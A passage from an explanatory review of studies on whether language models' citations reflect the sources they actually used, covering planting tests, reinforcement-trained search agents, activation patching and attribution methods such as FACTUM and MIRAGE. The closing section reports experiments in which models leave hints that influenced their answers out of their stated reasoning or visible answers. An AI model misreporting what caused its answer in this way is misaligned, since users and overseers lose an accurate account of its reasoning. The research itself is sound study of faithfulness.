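For an uncited passage, they knew without running the control that its rate would be zero. Their model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the same input gave the same output. Without the four words, the input was the same as the original, and they had chosen the passage because the model did not cite it for that sentence. The raw rate therefore needed no correction. For passages from another question, they had to run the control, and the model and three others cited the out-of-place passage in 17 of 7,625 cases.

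These are the attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of questions, three based on Wikipedia and one, RAGTruth, on other web pages:

| Question set | Uncited passage | Passage from another question | Passage cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% | 19.7% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% | 10.6% |

The first column shows the main result. On NQ, for example, the citation followed the planted words in 52 of 371 cases. The figures in the last column are less certain for the Wikipedia sets, which had only 61 to 123 cases each.

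Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. This has the same problem as Wallat and colleagues' summary, since the rate measures how often planted words can move a citation, not how often an untouched answer has an unfaithful one. The remaining citations may not be faithful either. A model could answer from memory and then cite the passage that best matches its answer, and adding four words to a passage that matches less well might not change that choice.

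### A rate that came from the selection

Khan and Bhuyan also show how easily a planting test can go wrong. Suppose an answer about the company report has two sentences, one citing page 17 and the other page 22. Someone plants words from the first sentence on page 22, runs the model again and counts a success if page 22 appears anywhere in the answer. Page 22 will probably appear anyway, because the model had already cited it for the second sentence.

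Khan and Bhuyan selected passages that the answer already cited, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the planted words, and counting in this way, the model cited the passage in 79% to 90% of cases. The attributable rate was therefore −10 to −21 percentage points, so the high citation rate is not evidence of post-rationalization. The rate fell because planting the words changed some answers enough that they no longer cited the passage. The positive rates in the last column of the table come from a stricter count that includes only citations attached to the matching sentence.

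This mistake does not explain Wallat and colleagues' 57%, which comes from passages the model had not cited at all. It could have affected their 55%, which comes from passages the model had cited for something else. But they say they counted only citations for the planted phrase, which avoids the mistake.

Randomness in the model's output is a more relevant concern. Without planting, an uncited passage is certain to stay uncited on a second run only if the model gives the same output each time. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 write answers twice from identical search results, and whether it cited a given source changed in 15% of cases. If Command R+ also varied from run to run, it would have cited some of the planted passages even without the planting. The share due to planting might therefore be somewhat lower than 57%, but subtracting 15 points would be wrong because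 the 15% includes both citations gained and citations lost.

Khan and Bhuyan also object to leaving out cases where the phrase did not recur. In their own control runs, with nothing planted, the four words recurred in 60% to 74% of answers, so recurrence does not show that the planting had any effect. But including every case lowers the 57% only to 39%, still far above the 14.0% they found on NQ.

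The two studies' results are close for random passages, at 12% for Command R+ and 10.8% for Qwen2.5-7B on NQ, and differ mainly for relevant ones. One possible reason is that Command R+ could cite several passages at once, so it could add a relevant passage that now contained the right name without dropping a better one. Another is that a passage about *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" comes much closer to supporting the answer than a speech by Nixon does. The studies also used different models, phrases and search methods, and no experiment has separated these causes.

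Neither study used whole pages. Four planted words make up a much smaller share of a page than of a 100-token passage, so planting might move page citations less often. But an annual report already has the words "capital spending" on many pages, including the table of contents, so a model that cites by matching words could cite the wrong page without any planting. Khan and Bhuyan used five passages per question, all from the same document for 186 of the 499 NQ questions, but they give no separate rate for those 186.

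### Agents trained to answer correctly

A model that learns to find correct answers in documents might also learn to cite the passages it uses. Khan and Bhuyan tested this idea on three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and the highly rewarded ones become more likely. *Search-R1* (2025) and *ReSearch* (2025) rewarded their agents mainly for final answers that matched a reference answer.

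*R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also rewarded its agent for good evidence. The agent copied the relevant text from its search results, and a different model tried to answer the question from that text. The reward rose with the accuracy of that model's answer. This encourages an agent to select enough evidence, but it does not check whether the agent used the evidence or cited the right passage for a sentence.

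Khan and Bhuyan gave all the models the same five passages for each question and planted words in uncited passages.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was significantly better than the original model. R-Search had a higher rate on all four sets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth (3.0 points). Even that difference was not significant when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages from other questions, or when they counted citations anywhere in the answer.

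The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points. On NQ, an improvement of that size would have cut the rate in half, so the training probably did not help that much. But it could have reduced the rate from 14% to 11% without the study detecting it. On RAGTruth, a seven-point improvement was impossible because the original rate was only 2.9%.

The agents had also learned to search repeatedly, but in this test they could not search and had to use an unfamiliar citation format. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the citation results might differ when an agent does its own searching. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the NQ questions, compared with 30% for the original model, so the results cover somewhat different questions for each model. The study also had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it could not isolate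 the effect of the rewards.

They think citations didn't improve because an agent loses no reward by citing the wrong passage. They propose adding a penalty during training whenever a citation follows planted words. This might only teach a model to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, where Khan and Bhuyan always put them. The model could still answer from memory and cite whichever passage seemed to fit best.

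Other ways of rewarding citations would not necessarily help either. *MCite-RL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for marking the same page region as the reference evidence does, which a model could do without using it. SelfCite's reward comes closer to measuring reliance because it depends on how removing the cited text affects the answer.

### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan's test shows that the model's citation was sensitive to the four planted words. It does not establish their claim that those words made the model cite a source "it did not use during inference", because the model could still have reached its answer in several ways.

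The model may have taken the answer from the original passage. In the *Dark Knight* example, it could have read Ledger's name in passage 1 and then cited passage 4 because it contained similar words. The new citation would be unfaithful, since passage 4 was not the source, but the model would not have answered from memory.

Abbas and colleagues' substitution test allows a rough comparison, because they also used Qwen2.5-7B on QAMPARI. Only 3 of the 124 claims they could classify (2.4%) came from memory, whereas 9.1% of citations followed planted words in Khan and Bhuyan's test. If the two rates were comparable, most of the citations that moved would belong to answers the model had taken from the passages. The comparison is weak because Abbas and colleagues tested only claims containing numbers, used a different prompt and had very few cases. Abbas and colleagues also point out that their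 test detects answers produced without the context, while Wallat and colleagues' test detects citations attached without support.

Alternatively, the model may have used the planted words. They were in the context before it wrote the second answer, so "Heath Ledger plays the" could have made it more likely to name Ledger. Passage 4 would then have had some causal effect on the answer, even though the model had reached the same answer without it the first time.

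The planted passage may also partly support the claim. Passage 4 was already about Batman and the Joker, and after the change it ended with the words "Heath Ledger plays the". A model that had to answer from the passages could reasonably treat this as weak evidence. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this objection and say that checking a sample of cases by hand would show how often it applies, but they did not do so. The objection is strongest when the planted words contain most of the claim. If someone added "capital spending was $48 million" to page 22, the page would fully support the answer, and citing it would be correct.

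Citations can also move between sources that both support a claim. Selvam and Ghosh took pairs of web pages that supported the same fact and rewrote one page in each pair, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists, keeping the facts the same. GPT-5.4 cited the version with headings and lists 0.50 more times per answer than the prose version, although it was not clearly more likely to cite that version at least once. So a page's layout can affect how often a model cites it even when the evidence stays the same. Selvam and Ghosh stress that they measured visible credit, not whether the model relied on the page.

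### Testing the answer and the citation together

A combined test would have to track both where the answer came from and what the citation followed in the same run, which none of these studies did. The influence score in *ProvenAI* comes close, but it counts a change in either the answer or the citations, so it does not distinguish the two.

In the company report, a tester could plant "capital spending was" on page 22, without the figure, and also change the $48 million to $52 million on pages 17 and 31. The possible results would then have different explanations:

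| Answer | Page cited | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| $52 million | 17 | The model used the report, and the citation did not follow the planted words |
| $52 million | 22 | The model took the figure from page 17 or 31 but cited the planted words |
| $48 million | 22 | The model answered from memory and cited the planted words |
| $48 million | 17 | The model answered from memory and cited a page that now contradicts it |

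The tester would also have to run the model with only the figures changed, with only the words planted, and with neither change. If the model cited page 22 with neither change, the planted words would not explain the citation. If the model's output varied between runs, the tester would need to run each version several times.

Another control would be to plant an equal number of unrelated words on page 22, to check whether any odd text at the end of a page attracts citations. The tester could also plant a paraphrase, such as "the amount invested in buildings and equipment came to". If the citation moved just as often, the model would be responding to the meaning and not only to the wording. Planting the words at different places on the page would show whether their position matters.

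Even then, the duplicate on page 31 would leave it unclear which page had supplied the $52 million, as it does in removal and substitution tests. Planting also has its own limit, as Wallat and colleagues acknowledge, because their test assumes the added text does not change how the model produces its answer. They write that checking this would require examining the model's internal states as it answers.

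## What happens inside the model when it cites

A tester who edits a document sees only how the output changes. Researchers who have a model's parameters can also record the numbers it computes while it answers, and overwrite some of them to see how that affects the output. They have mostly done this with small open models, because the companies that make the strongest models rarely release the parameters.

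### Layers, attention heads and MLPs

A language model represents each token of its text as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to every vector. Llama-3.1-8B, which two of the studies below used, has 32 layers.

Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads, of which this model has 32 per layer, copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head gives weights to that token and the earlier ones, and the weights add up to 1, so researchers can see where the head takes its information from. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) then works on each token's vector separately. MLPs seem to store much of the factual knowledge a model learns in training. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and tokens with higher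 logits are more likely. (ContextCite uses the same word for a different quantity.)

If a model takes the $48 million from page 17, attention heads must carry the figure from there to where the model is writing. If it recalls the figure from training, MLPs probably supply most of it. Both can contribute to one answer, so MLP activity doesn't rule out that the model used the page.

### Activation patching

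Activations are the values a model computes as it runs, and activation patching copies some of them from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's output with the saved version. If this makes the model more likely to answer "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component carried information about the landmark. Patching a component that handles only features the prompts share, such as being in English and about a location, changes nothing.

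Researchers can patch activations in two directions. Denoising copies a component's activations from a "clean" run, which shows the behaviour of interest, into a "corrupted" run, which doesn't, to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies them from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour.

Corrupting a component and restoring it can give different answers about whether the model relies on it. If either of two components can do a job, corrupting one changes little, just as deleting one of two pages that give the same figure changes little. Some models have backup attention heads that take over when another head fails. If a behaviour needs both components, restoring only one has no effect.

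Researchers usually measure the result as a difference between the logits of two competing tokens, and put it on a common scale:

*score = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)*

Suppose the logit for opening a citation is 3 points above the logit for ending the sentence in the clean run, and 5 points below it in the corrupted run. If a patch raises the difference from −5 to −1, the score is (−1 + 5) / (3 + 5), or 0.5, so the patch has closed half the gap between the two runs. A score of 0 means no recovery, and 1 means full recovery.

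### How Llama decides whether to cite

Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to study citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model each short factual question twice, once with a relevant one-sentence document and once with an irrelevant sentence of similar structure. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They instructed the model to cite the document as [1] if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

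After the answer "Kampala", the model could open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers compared the logits of these two tokens. For the patching, they kept only questions that shared a sentence template and for which the model clearly preferred the bracket in one run and the full stop in the other.

They found three stages. In the first layer, an MLP modifies the vector for "Uganda" in the document, and the model then connects this vector with "Uganda" in the question. Patching the activations at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour, even though the question is identical in both runs. The vector there seems to record that the document mentions the same country.

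Many heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 then combine signals. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed over 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. In the late layers, a few components raise the bracket's logit relative to the full stop's.

Citing was therefore easy to disrupt and hard to induce. Van Dort and Heuss suggest this is because several conditions must all hold before the model cites. Damage from patching could also explain part of the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that simply damages a model can weaken its preference between two tokens, which would look like a loss of citing behaviour. Van Dort and Heuss also acknowledge that the logit difference can't show whether a component promotes the bracket or suppresses the full stop.

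### Turning citations up and down

Van Dort and Heuss next scaled the outputs of the components they had found to try to correct the model's citation mistakes. When they increased the outputs of components that promote citing by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, and its answers hardly changed. When they reduced the outputs of components needed for citing to 60% of normal, the model dropped 9 of 13 spurious citations and gave slightly fewer correct answers.

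The same components were much less effective with several documents. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, the researchers counted a response's citations as correct only if it cited every required document and no others. Increasing the components' outputs by 20% raised the share that passed from 0.1% to just 2.4%. Some responses failed because the model wrote "from Document 1" instead of using brackets.

We would expect these results if the components control how readily the model cites. A model that cites more often will sometimes cite the right set of documents, even if it hasn't become better at choosing them. The original experiment could not study that choice because it had only one document to cite. The most important step in a page citation is choosing the page number, and van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model does this.

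### Whether citing runs parallel to answering

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a citation can come from "a separate, heuristic-based process that runs in parallel to answer generation". Patching at the answer token had less effect on whether the model cited than patching at several other places. They had expected the model's representation of the answer to be one of the main influences if citations were faithful.

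This evidence is weaker than it seems because they located the components involved in citing but not those that produce the answer, so they could not check whether the two sets overlap. They acknowledge this limitation and propose mapping both sets.

Patching also detects only what differs between the two runs. Llama may well have answered "Kampala" in both, from the document in one and from memory in the other. If so, the answer itself could not explain why the model cited in only one run. Only the answer's origin would differ, and the model might not record that at the answer token. Van Dort and Heuss also place the last stage of the citing decision at that token, so it is not clear that the answer's representation plays only a small part.

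Matching the entity may also be part of reading the document rather than a shortcut around it. To take "Kampala" from the document, the model has to connect the Uganda in the question with the Uganda in the document. The same match could help it find the answer and later help it decide to cite. A person looking up capital spending in the company report would also start by searching for those words.

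On the single-document questions, steering could add missing citations while barely changing the answers, which suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. But on HotpotQA, the intervention that improved the citations also raised the share of correct answers from 0.55 to 0.64. Some of the components may therefore help with answering too, although responses that refer to the documents more may just be more likely to contain the expected words.

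A better test would give the model a relevant document in both runs but vary whether its answer came from the document or from its training. Suppose the document states that Gulu is the capital of Uganda. Researchers could choose prompts that lead the same model to answer "Gulu" in one run and "Kampala" in the other. If the citing components behaved the same way in both runs, citing would not depend on whether the model had used the document.

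For now, the study supports the narrower conclusion that whether this model cites depends heavily on whether the document and the question mention the same thing. That might help explain why Khan and Bhuyan could move a citation by adding four words to another passage, though they used a different model and nobody has looked for the same components in it.

### Stored knowledge and correct citations

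In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs that a citation is wrong. They had two Llama models write long reports from up to 15 documents, and measured each model's activations as it wrote the number in each citation. A larger Llama model labelled a citation as correct if the cited document supported the claim.

FACTUM uses four scores. Two of them compare the directions of vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

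| Score | What it measures | Correct citations, 3B model | Correct citations, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual alignment | Cosine similarity between the citation's vector and the document tokens that a head gives most weight | Higher | Mixed |
| Attention to the first token | Share of a head's attention on the first token of the whole text | Higher | Higher |
| Parametric force | Length of the vector that the MLP adds | Higher | Higher |
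| Pathway alignment | Cosine similarity between what the attention heads add and what the MLP adds | Higher | Mixed |

The results for the 8B model were mixed because they depended on which of three kinds of classifier the researchers used to choose the features.

In both models, the MLPs made larger changes (higher parametric force) when the citation was correct. This was surprising because earlier work had blamed unsupported statements on models relying too much on stored knowledge. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model uses what it knows to corroborate the documents.

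That is possible, but the length of an MLP's output vector doesn't show what the output contains. MLPs do more than recall facts, and van Dort and Heuss found some that helped match entities and start citations. A large change might mean only that the model was confident about which number to write. Well-known facts may also be easier to cite correctly because documents state them more plainly.

FACTUM is moderately useful for detecting wrong citations. Its best AUROC for the 8B model was 0.737 (guessing gives 0.5), compared with 0.670 for a much simpler measure based on how low a probability the model assigned to its own text. The best version of FACTUM caught about 69% of the wrong citations, but only a third of the citations it flagged were wrong.

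FACTUM predicts whether the cited document supports the claim, not whether the model relied on it. One might even expect post-rationalization to produce correct citations alongside strong stored knowledge. Dassen and colleagues reply that correct citations also showed closer alignment with the documents, but this held consistently only in the smaller model.

### Attention as evidence of use

Attention weights seem to offer a simpler way to find out which page a model used. If the heads gave page 17 a lot of weight while the model was writing "$48 million", the figure may have come from there, but the weights alone don't prove it. *MMLongCite* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared attention with citations and answers as part of a larger benchmark. The benchmark has 2,280 examples drawn from documents, photographs and videos, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, and its current version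 covers 28 models.

These are some of the results for questions about single long documents:

| Model | Answer score | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 80.9 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 72.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.9 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.2 | 5.9 |

The smaller models in the table answered much better than they cited, while the larger ones did about equally well at both. As in CiteVQA, the gap between the answer and citation scores does not measure the share of right answers with bad citations. Across the benchmark, citation quality also fell faster than answer quality as contexts grew longer. Low citation scores cannot show that small models don't base their answers on the context, here or in *L-CiteEval*, although Zhou and colleagues take the gap as a sign that they don't.

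They added up the attention each response gave to each image in the context and checked whether the evidence was among the ten images with the most. Qwen2.5-VL-7B often gave the evidence high attention but still cited badly, and in those cases its answers scored an average of 38.9 out of 100. They call this a failure to use what the model had seen.

The test covered only two models and 40 examples of at most 16,000 tokens, because storing attention weights takes a lot of memory. A short context may contain few images, which makes it easier for the evidence to reach the top ten. A wrong answer also doesn't show that the model didn't use the evidence, since it might read the table on page 17 and take the number from the wrong row.

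People who reviewed 120 failures by each of two models, without using attention data, found something similar. Qwen2.5-VL-72B cited at least one correct image but gave a wrong answer in 77.5% of its failures, compared with 48.3% for the 7B model. Larger models seem to find the right page more often and then have trouble working out the answer from it.

Attention is incomplete evidence of use because a weight shows only how much a head takes from a token. The effect on the answer also depends on what the head copies and what later layers do with it. Heads often put a large share of their attention on the first token of a text, which is why FACTUM scores it separately, but that token usually carries no information about the question. Adding up attention across all heads also mixes the heads that matter for an answer with those that don't.

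*Citation Failure* (2025) compares a method that weights every attention head equally with one that keeps only the heads that best pick out relevant documents. A third method, AT2, learns weights for the heads so that their combined attention predicts the effect of removing a source. Because AT2 checks attention against removal scores, it has the same trouble with repeated facts as those scores do.

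### MIRAGE

In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) presented MIRAGE, a two-step method meant to replace the citations a model writes with citations worked out from its internal calculations.

The method first looks for the tokens in an answer that depend on the documents. For each token, it compares the model's predictions with and without the documents using KL divergence, which is larger the more the two sets of probabilities differ. The version that needs no labelled examples selects tokens whose score is at least one standard deviation above the average for that answer.

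MIRAGE then looks for the source of each selected token. Suppose the model writes "48" with the company report in its context and would have written "50" without it. For each token in the report, MIRAGE calculates a gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to that token would affect the difference between the probabilities of "48" and "50". It keeps the tokens with the largest gradients, such as the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. It could cite pages in the same way if each token were labeled with its page number.

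In one example, a model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited a document about security systems. The document explained only how to stop the siren after setting it off by accident. The entailment model TRUE accepted the citation, probably because the wording was similar, but MIRAGE found no source for the sentence.

On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human judgements of support 86.7% of the time after some calibration, compared with 84.2% for TRUE with machine translation. On longer answers, Qi and colleagues used TRUE to judge both MIRAGE's citations and the models' own. MIRAGE raised citation F1 from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr 7B, but only from 26.0 to 27.6 for Llama 2 7B, where it lowered precision. Neither model was specially trained to cite, and both left more than half of their sentences uncited, so their own citations were a weak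 baseline.

All of these scores measure whether the cited text supports the answer, not whether the model relied on it. Qi and colleagues argue that their method should be more faithful than an outside judge because it uses the model's own calculations. That is a good reason to test the method, for example by comparing its citations with removal scores, which measure how the answer changes when text is removed.

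MIRAGE's first step may also fail to select the $48 million figure if the model could have produced it without the document, even when the model took it from page 17. Abbas and colleagues found the same weakness in their own detector.

MIRAGE has one advantage over removal in a repetitive document. Its second step keeps both page 17 and page 31 in place, so it can measure how sensitive the model is to each. But a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, which may differ from the effect of losing a whole page. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and the computation grows with the length of the document and the number of selected tokens. Qi and colleagues tested it on models of up to 7 billion parameters with a few retrieved passages, far less text than an annual report.

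### The comparison with stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and experiments have found that this text can also leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers added hints such as "the answer is C" to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer, and in 55.4% of them the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer that users see. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models documents that contradicted their training and found 71 pairs of responses in which a model reached opposite conclusions about the same question. The reasoning in these pairs was nearly as similar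 as in pairs with the same conclusion (0.784 against 0.817, where 1 means identical). A model can also write a citation without accurately reporting what caused its answer. But reasoning comes before the answer and can help produce it, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A page number written after the answer cannot help produce it, so results about reasoning apply more closely to systems that choose their evidence first. The hint experiments also show only that models omit influences, whereas an unfaithful citation may name a page that did not influence the answer.
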